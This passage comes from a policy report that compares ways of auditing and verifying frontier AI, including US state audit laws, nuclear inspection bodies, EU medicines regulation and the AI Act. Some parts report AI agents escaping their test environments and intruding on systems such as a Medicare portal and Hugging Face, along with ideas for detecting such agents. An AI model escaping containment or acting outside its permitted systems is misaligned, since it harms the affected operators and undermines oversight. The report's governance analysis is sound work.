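The third difficulty is that developers pay the auditors who judge them. Illinois and SB 813 both forbid payment that depends on the result, and Illinois also forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. California's Assembly Bill 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) goes further on conflicts of interest. Auditors cannot evaluate systems they helped to build, and anyone who had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of an audit within the past 12 months cannot work on that audit. But lawmakers dropped a ban on auditors taking a job with the developer in the year after an audit, and the final version forbids job talks only while the audit lasts.

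None of the three laws prevents a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. A joint body could reduce the temptation to do so by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors. This may be a better reason to share audits than the modest saving in the hypothetical bill.

Large companies could also write the standards to suit themselves. A rule that assumes a safety department of fifty people would burden a developer that employs forty in total. Illinois requires the developers it covers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, which gives whoever writes those practices some influence over audits. California's agency must consult startups as appropriate, but it does not have to give them a vote. Under INPO's arrangement, members contribute and the institute decides. This would protect small companies better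 if the institute's leaders did not depend on the largest members for most of their budget.

| | Illinois | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year | The state designates expert auditors that apply; no developer has to use one | Auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state law |
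| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before, counting affiliates | Auditors that seek designation | Auditors of AI systems, with separate professional rules for licensed accountants |
| Timing | Audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | The agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |

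California and New York passed laws on frontier developers before Illinois did, but those laws require companies only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) identified Illinois's law as the only American AI law that requires audits. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers.

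An Illinois audit checks only whether a developer has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. In an earlier version of the Illinois bill, the maximum penalty for a first violation, including failure to have an audit, was $1 million. That is no more than Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate for the cost of a moderate-assurance audit, although a later violation could bring a $3 million penalty.

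Few small developers will have to comply with Illinois's frontier AI law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models now exceed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law covers foreign developers if people in Illinois can use their models, but Cohere and Mistral are below the threshold on current estimates. If they cross it with revenue of no more than $500 million, they will have to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but they won't need an audit. EU duties on general-purpose models apply separately.

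California's rules could still affect what small developers pay for a voluntary audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (Bauer-Kahan) (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run the auditor programme in an earlier version of the bill. If registration fees had to recover $5 million from 50 auditors, each would owe $100,000 and presumably pass some of it on to clients. SB 813 may save money by requiring the agency to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements, where practicable. It also makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. That could give a small developer a reason to buy a voluntary audit.

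## What do nuclear inspection and monitoring bodies offer as models?

INPO inspects companies that chose to join it. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had a harder task, because the state under inspection might lie and could keep inspectors out by force. They created three bodies that advocates of joint AI checks could copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material around the world. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends inspectors from each country into the other's plants. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is still only a preparatory commission, runs sensors that detect explosions.

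| | IAEA | ABACC | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether states divert nuclear material to weapons or hide it | Whether Brazil and Argentina use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes | Whether anyone has set off a nuclear explosion |
| Who founded it | States, in 1957, after an American proposal | Brazil and Argentina, in 1991 | States that signed the test ban treaty, in 1996 |
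| Who pays | Member states, with richer ones paying more | The two governments, equally | Signatory states, with richer ones paying more |
| What inspectors may see | Records, material and declared sites; other places too in states that accept an extra protocol | Records, material and sites in the other country | Nothing on site until the treaty is in force; sensor data until then |
| What follows a violation | A report to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly | The other state may suspend or end the agreement, and notifies the UN and the Organization of American States | No formal step yet; each government judges the data for itself |

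### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the UN in December 1953. The United States could not keep nuclear technology to itself for long, so he offered to share its civilian uses under international supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this offer into a firmer bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, though suppliers could export nuclear material to them only under IAEA checks. The treaty did not require the five states that already had nuclear weapons to accept checks, and inspectors see only the civilian sites that those states offer.

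The agency still both helps its members and inspects them. Its head, Rafael Grossi, writes in Hindustan Times' *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone* that it works with more than 100 countries to bring radiotherapy to people who have no access to it. Argentina had nominated Grossi for UN secretary-general, so he had reason to present the agency's record well. Still, such help gives poorer members a reason to value an organisation that also inspects them.

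The inspections rest on material accounting. A plant's operator records the nuclear material it holds, receives and ships. About once a year the operator measures everything on the site, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 50 kg and measures 107 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 110 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The cause may be innocent, since material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to judge whether errors could explain the gap, and how close it is to a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235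 in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

Iran's stockpile shows how the measure works. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If all of it was at 60%:

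440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This is where the widely reported figure of ten weapons comes from, although Iran would first have had to enrich the uranium further.

Accounting leaves more material uncertain at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there therefore also need seals, cameras and continuous monitoring. Inspectors of a very large data centre would have the same problem, because a small percentage of unexplained chip time could be a large amount of computing.

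Nuclear material accounting cannot find material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. In 1997, 40 years after the IAEA was founded, its members agreed on the Additional Protocol, which most states have since accepted. The protocol lets inspectors collect environmental samples and visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

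### Iran and the limits of enforcement

The IAEA cannot punish a country for breaking its obligations. Its board of 35 states decides whether a breach has occurred and reports it to the UN. This took years with Iran, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) describes. The agency had been asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites since 2018, and the board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The board then put off the report three times before voting for it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. A binding Security Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia and China, both permanent members, had opposed the report, so many observers regarded the referral as largely symbolic, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

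The inspectors had lost access by the time of the vote. Israel began its attack the day after the board's June 2025 finding. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, partly because the agency had not condemned the attacks. Iran denies any non-compliance. It has not let inspectors return to the bombed enrichment plants, and the IAEA does not know how much of the stockpile survived. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, which could be nearly five significant quantities.

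Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments credit the IAEA with building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. He was responding to critics of an AI equivalent who had called the agency a failure. The Iranian case supports him on monitoring, since inspectors found uranium traces at hidden sites and had a detailed estimate of the stockpile. It also shows that a state can end inspectors' access by passing a law, and that any penalty then depends on the permanent members of the Security Council. Two of those members, the United States and China, host nearly all frontier AI developers.

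Inspectors can regain access to a site after losing it. Grossi describes a visit to Deir ez-Zor in Syria, which the IAEA had judged very likely to be the site of a secret reactor. Syria's new government admitted the inspectors, and the agency settled its remaining questions. But Israel had bombed the site in 2007, and finishing the inspection took almost two decades and a change of government.

### An "IAEA for AI"

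In 2023, several academics, companies and public figures, including the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, proposed an IAEA for AI. Belfield complains that nobody offered a substantive plan at the time, and he tries to supply one. His International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance with them, and help countries get access to AI and its benefits. Like the IAEA, it would inspect particular firms and facilities. Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a body that would certify whole jurisdictions instead.

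Belfield sets out five phases, each of which would build on institutions that already existed. The table compares these phases with what states and companies had done by late 2026.

| Phase | Belfield's plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First evaluations | AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models during 2025 and share results with partners, at least in confidence | The UK's institute tests leading models; no rule obliges it to share the results |
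| 2. A stronger Network | Institutes build secure ways to exchange data, and specialise in different risks | Three joint exercises, with no reported test of an unreleased model |
| 3. Common safeguards | States use AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and standards, perhaps with a permanent secretariat | Non-binding guidance on automated tests; no agreed thresholds |
| 4. Monitoring | The agency compares companies' conduct with their promises, then tries remote monitoring of chips | Evaluators inside some companies, on terms the companies negotiated |
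| 5. Inspections | The agency tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centres | The joint pledges of autumn 2026 provide for none |

Belfield expected progress to take years or decades. The IAEA's first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not agree on a model for full inspections until the early 1970s. By his count, 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency. This history is a good reason not to dismiss the Network for having no powers yet. But the IAEA took 40 years to gain access to undeclared sites, which would be much too slow for AI because developers release new models every few months.

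Belfield puts inspections last because states and companies resist them. Soviet objections to foreign inspectors held up arms control during the Cold War, until the two sides settled in the early 1970s for satellites, seismographs and other methods that needed no cooperation. In the 1990s, American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He would therefore restrict visits to the largest data centres. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

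To give states a reason to accept even this, Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT's export rule. Members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards. Stockpiling would not help a state avoid the rule for long, because chips go out of date quickly. China would probably stay outside, and Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and might strike excluded countries as unfair, as the NPT does. He names the United Arab Emirates among the states likely to object. The Emirates have since signed the Call for Control, but that text does not put any country's chip supply at risk.

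Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, revived the comparison when he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control in September 2026. He likened the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews, which cites his remarks to the newspaper VG. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a new IAEA-like body within the UN, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. He also wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the idea, since those groups are more focused.

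The statement calls for less than an IAEA. Its phrase "enable verification", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), could mean that the institution publishes methods or trains experts, without employing inspectors. The Norwegian fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) makes the institution sound stronger, as one that would summon states that had crossed the limits. The English wording provides only for a meeting of states after someone has crossed a threshold, and does not require them to do anything there.

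When an interviewer asked what such an appeal would change, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said that Norway had little choice but to use diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries led the research. Guterres welcomed the initiative, and in November he asked states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). By comparison, the IAEA, which both superpowers supported, was founded more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech.

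### How Brazil and Argentina came to inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina began by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities and brought in the IAEA later. In the 1980s, neither country had nuclear weapons or belonged to the NPT. But both were enriching uranium in plants that no foreign inspector had seen, so each had reason to suspect the other of wanting a bomb.

Argentina and Brazil moved in small steps. In 1985, soon after both countries had returned to civilian rule, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney set up a joint group on nuclear policy. Alfonsín invited Sarney to Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Sarney showed him a Brazilian one the next year. Specialists also made visits. In 1990, the two countries agreed to account for their nuclear material in the same way, and in July 1991 they created ABACC to check those accounts.

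Argentine and Brazilian inspectors examine plants in each other's countries. Most work for their own country's nuclear authorities, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions, so the agency needs only a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro.

Outsiders might reasonably have worried that two friendly neighbours would overlook each other's breaches. In December 1991, Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that gave the IAEA its own right to verify the two countries' nuclear material. It came into force in 1994. The two agencies coordinate their inspections and share some equipment, but each must reach its own conclusion. The bilateral system was already working when Argentina joined the global Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil joined in 1998.

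Brazil later tested how well the arrangement could protect industrial secrets. It did not want IAEA inspectors to see the design of the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende. In 2004, the two sides agreed that inspectors would check the uranium going in and out while screens hid parts of the machines. AI developers and testers have a similar aim when they use secure hardware to keep model weights hidden from testers and test prompts hidden from developers.

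In an AI counterpart, two or three middle powers could inspect each other's developers. French auditors could examine Cohere and Canadian auditors could examine Mistral, with the right to see the same kinds of records. The two governments, which both signed the Paris Call, could begin with visits, agree on a common format for safety records, and then set up a small office. A larger international body could later check the results, as the IAEA does in South America.

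Brazil and Argentina inspected each other because each was the other's main worry. Canada has little reason to fear the French developer Mistral, and even a flawless Franco-Canadian inspection system would have revealed nothing about the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal. The United States and China are more like Brazil and Argentina in this respect, but they have agreed only to talk. Inspecting each other would mainly give middle powers inspectors who had worked inside a developer and procedures that a wider agreement could adopt.

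It is also hard to know how much ABACC achieved by itself. Alfonsín and Sarney had decided to end the rivalry between Brazil and Argentina before ABACC was created in 1991, so its inspections may have confirmed their decision more than they caused it. Even so, the system has continued through many changes of government in both countries, after the presidents who trusted each other had left office.

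### A monitoring system for a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It can come into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. These include the United States and China, which signed but never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories nevertheless built most of the monitoring system, which now costs roughly $130 million a year.

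The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, and about nine-tenths of them are ready. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also detect radioactive gases. All the stations send data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts combine the readings to work out when and where an event happened. Any signatory can have the raw data as well as the analysts' bulletins.

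North Korea's nuclear explosion in October 2006 was the first real test of the nuclear test-ban treaty's unfinished monitoring system. Seismic stations around the world recorded the explosion, although its yield was below one kiloton. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground nuclear test. The seismic data located the explosion, and the xenon helped show that it was nuclear. A small state with no spy satellites could examine this evidence itself instead of relying on an American or Chinese account.

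The Vienna centre leaves each government to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. This has probably helped keep rivals in the system, since a state can supply data without agreeing in advance to accept anyone's verdict. The monitoring stations also provide signatories with civilian benefits by supplying data for tsunami warnings.

Nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, and even then 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's executive council would have to approve one. States also have some control over the stations on their territory. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for a time. Stations in other countries kept working, which is a good reason to spread sensors widely.

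An AI monitoring centre could start with what its members can observe without needing anyone's permission. It could buy satellite images of large data centres, collect records of power connections and chip shipments, and send the same analysis to every member. Members such as Estonia and Kenya would then not have to pay for their own analysis or accept an American estimate without checking it.

Members could also place sensors on their own networks, for example by running decoy servers that attract AI agents and sharing logs of suspicious activity on real servers. A stray file like the one the agent created in the Medicare portal may look like a nuisance on its own, but analysts who found the same pattern in ten countries could recognise that one system was responsible and warn other members. Members could do this without the consent of any developer or host state. But the logs would be useful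 only if someone read them, and Australian officials learned of their breach from OpenAI's email.

Neither power sensors nor network sensors would reveal what a model inside a data centre can do. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a dangerous training run can draw the same power as a harmless one. Network sensors would usually detect an agent only after it had left the developer's systems, and its operator might have routed it through rented computers in a third country. A shared system could therefore give early warning of incidents, but only weak evidence of whether anyone was keeping to a training limit.

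### Copying, measuring and civilian uses

Nuclear material accounting works because stealing plutonium reduces the plant's stock. If a thief takes 8 kg, a careful inventory can expose the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could carry it abroad in about 13 minutes. Once a developer publishes the weights, inspectors cannot count or recall the copies.

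Belfield answers the objection that AI is mere software by arguing that only the trained model is intangible. Training it takes expensive machines and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can find. This is a fair answer for rules on training, but it does not help with a stolen or published model. An AI agency could not recover such a model the way inspectors can recover missing uranium and put it back under seal, so it would have to put much more effort into preventing theft than the IAEA's accounting approach suggests.

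The significant quantity also has no good equivalent in AI. Inspectors in Japan and Brazil can weigh the same sample and get nearly the same answer, while the American, British and Singaporean institutes initially got quite different scores when they tested the same model. A model's abilities can change after a test, when someone gives it better tools or instructions. The IAEA has been able to keep its thresholds for decades because physics does not change, but an AI agency would have to revise its own repeatedly as developers learned to get more from the same computing power.

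However, the nuclear thresholds are less objective than they look. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics of the IAEA argued in the 1990s that a skilled state could make a weapon with far less than the agency's threshold of 8 kg. The members kept the figure because inspectors needed a common one to plan their work. States could likewise agree on an imperfect test of AI models' hacking skill and on exactly how to run it. This would give them a consistent trigger for closer inspection, but a score below the trigger would not prove that a model is safe.

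Civilian use is harder to distinguish from harmful use with AI than with uranium. Uranium's enrichment level is a rough guide to its purpose. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67%, while weapons need about 90%, so a stockpile at 60% is hard to explain as ordinary reactor fuel. An AI model can use the same abilities to find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief. Inspectors would have to look at who had access to the model, with what safeguards, and what those people did with it. They would therefore have to examine far more organisations than the IAEA visits.

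Wide civilian use of AI also weakens the bargain that made nuclear inspection acceptable. In the 1950s, a country that wanted a reactor needed help from one of the few countries that could build one, and accepted inspection in return. Governments can now buy access to a commercial AI model or download an open one without admitting inspectors, so an AI inspection agency would have to offer them something the market does not already provide.

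Belfield cites three proposals that Anne Bouverot, France's envoy for the 2025 Paris AI summit, took from a French government commission: a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to finance computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The first two would give poorer states a reason to join the third, but would do less to persuade the United States or China, which already have the technology and would be the main subjects of inspection.

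## What do shared regulators and certification schemes offer as models?

Pharmaceutical companies show European regulators their trial data and open their factories to inspectors because they cannot sell a new drug in the EU otherwise. Airlines, shipowners and banks accept similar scrutiny in return for access to foreign airports, harbours and financial markets. Governments can impose these conditions through domestic law, without a treaty for sending inspectors into an unwilling country. An AI equivalent would be a market-access condition, a rule that companies may sell or use a model in a territory only if it meets stated safety requirements. Smaller states could share the checking through a joint regulator that examines models, or through a body that certifies whether each country supervises its own developers properly.

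### How medicines regulators divide the work

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has about 900 staff and can call on several thousand experts from national agencies, who do most of the scientific assessment. A company with a new cancer drug sends EMA one application. The agency's committee for human medicines, on which every member state has a seat, picks two members to lead separate reviews with teams from their home agencies. The rest of the committee comments, the company answers a joint list of questions, and the committee gives its opinion within 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer. The European Commission then decides for all 27 countries. Companies pay for the review, and EMA passes part of the money to the agencies that did the work. Malta can therefore rely on, say, Swedish and Dutch specialists and still vote on the result.

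European and American regulators, working separately, reached the same conclusion on more than nine out of ten of the new-drug applications that both considered between 2014 and 2016. They could both be wrong when they agree, but AI institutes have not yet shown anything like that consistency in judging dangerous capabilities.

Regulators that pool their reviews can still rely on the same bad evidence. In 2014, French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, an Indian laboratory that ran studies for makers of generic drugs, and found that staff had manipulated heart tracings for at least five years. In January 2015, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 versions of medicines that depended on the laboratory's studies, although it had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients. The French inspection protected the whole group, but regulators had already trusted the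 manufacturers' contractor for years. A joint AI regulator that mainly read developers' own test reports would run the same risk.

Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK have a lighter arrangement called the Access Consortium. A company applies to have a medicine approved in two or more of these countries at about the same time, and the regulators divide the review. One might review the manufacturing data while another reviews the clinical trials, and they comment on each other's reports. Each country then makes its own decision under its own law, so none gives up any authority.

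The World Health Organization's prequalification programme helps countries with fewer specialists. Its assessors examine medicines and vaccines and inspect the factories, and UN agencies such as UNICEF buy from the resulting list. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO also shares its full reports in confidence with national regulators, who aim to decide on the product within 90 days. Manufacturers take part largely because the buyers are large. A group of governments could try the same with AI by buying only models that had passed a joint review. They would not need a law against selling other models.

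Medicines are easier to regulate than AI models in one respect, because an approved drug should stay the same. If a company changes how it makes the drug, EU law requires it to notify regulators or get their approval first, depending on how much the change could affect the drug. AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often, so a joint regulator would need a similar rule for which changes require a new test.

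### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is the closest existing equivalent of EMA for frontier AI. It supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires these providers to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Some of the documentation duties do not apply to open-source models.

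Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and an open licence does not exempt them. They must evaluate their models, try to break the safeguards, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so a developer like Mistral can face these duties before it counts as a frontier developer in California.

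The duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission's power to fine model providers still took effect that August.

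The Commission can now request documents from a provider under Article 91 of the Act and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million maximum would be 30% of turnover, although the Commission could choose a much smaller fine.

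Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to help companies comply, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the law. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

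The Code contains details that the Paris Call lacks. With some exceptions, it expects signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. It also sets deadlines for a first incident report: two days after the company learns that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for four weeks before it told Australia. But companies send the reports required by the Code to European authorities, so a government outside the EU could still hear nothing.

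### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers. One set of questions covered safety, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined the office's informal talks.

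Accounts of the next step also differ. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission had contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. But Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters that the Commission had sent the companies specific questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

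The Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or found a breach.

Virkkunen said that the companies reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the reports did not give her an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot fix that lack of knowledge, which also explains the first eight weeks of the Medicare case.

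The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office, which has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But unlike EMA, it has no large pool of national agencies that routinely take turns assessing new models.

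### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The legal dispute concerns unreleased models. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

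The Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's sources. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing the models, as well as from selling them. This argument seems better than the first because it does not depend on where an escaped agent did damage. But courts have not ruled on it, and until they do, a company has some room to argue that its most dangerous internal work is outside the law.

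Under medicines law, a company needs permission from national authorities to give an experimental drug to volunteers, long before it applies to sell the drug.

| | New medicines reviewed by EMA | General-purpose models under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before sale | Needed | Not needed |
| Testing before sale | National authorities must approve trials on people | Disputed |
| Who does the assessment | Experts from national agencies | The company, with outside evaluators in some cases; the AI Office can step in |
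| Who makes the final decision | The Commission, for all member states | The Commission, for all member states |

Other states could copy the EU's model of joint review and joint decisions only by giving up some control. EU governments accepted that because they already shared a market, a court and a Commission. Canada and Australia do not share these, so the Access Consortium's model, in which regulators review together but each country makes its own decision, would suit them better.

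### Certifying a country's supervision

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the companies to national regulators. The twelve authors include two Microsoft employees, as well as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Their scheme would work as follows:

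1. States agree on minimum standards for risks that they all want to avoid, above all threats to public safety. Leading regulators help others build similar agencies.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. One version would require licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, for companies that use a lot of compute, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
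3. The organisation checks whether a state has passed the law and can enforce it. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states refuse AI products whose supply chain includes an uncertified state. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to it.
5. In a stronger version, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to get its certificate.

The example thresholds are consistent with each other, since 1,000 H100 chips would need about a month to reach 10^24 operations. But the 30,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that total in about 23 hours. States that adopted the 10^24 threshold today would have to license many models that nobody considers frontier AI. Trager and colleagues expected the threshold to need adjusting.

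The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that each member usually has to decide to punish a violator and would rather another member did it. If the restrictions are already in domestic law, they apply unless a government acts to change them. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one important market could lead a series of others to leave. They also cite research which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds because many of those treaties were about trade to begin with.

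The design protects trade secrets fairly well, since American officials would examine American developers and no foreign inspector would need to see the models. But the people who write the standards might have to know how developers train the leading models, and they could leak that knowledge. For smaller states, the most useful part may be an optional service in which the organisation's staff inspect companies on a government's behalf, while the government still imposes any penalties. A country with only one developer could then qualify for a certificate without building a whole agency.

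It is harder to see how border controls would work, because a port official can turn away a ship but cannot tell from inspecting an imported pump which AI model an engineer used to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The import rule would be more practical for models that companies sell directly, as online services or inside other software.

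No organisation certifies countries on how they regulate AI, and the EU might fail such a test because the AI Act does not license developers or data centres. The United States has no binding federal equivalent of the Act, so certified countries would have to bar most of the leading models as soon as the scheme began. Whether companies and governments would believe the threat of a ban depends on how large the certified countries' markets are.

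### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues based their scheme on three organisations that set standards and assess states but leave the penalties to others.

| | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | How states supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control | How states carry out rules on ships and ports | Whether states have laws against money laundering and enforce them |
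| Who acts on a bad result | Other states' aviation authorities | Port authorities | Banks, investors and other governments |
| What they can do | Ban or restrict the country's airlines | Inspect, delay or turn away its ships | Make extra checks on its customers, or stop lending |

Thailand's experience illustrates how ICAO's assessments work. After auditors found serious weaknesses in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded the country. Thailand created a new aviation authority and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the country's rating until 2025. States with fewer resources can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its officials.

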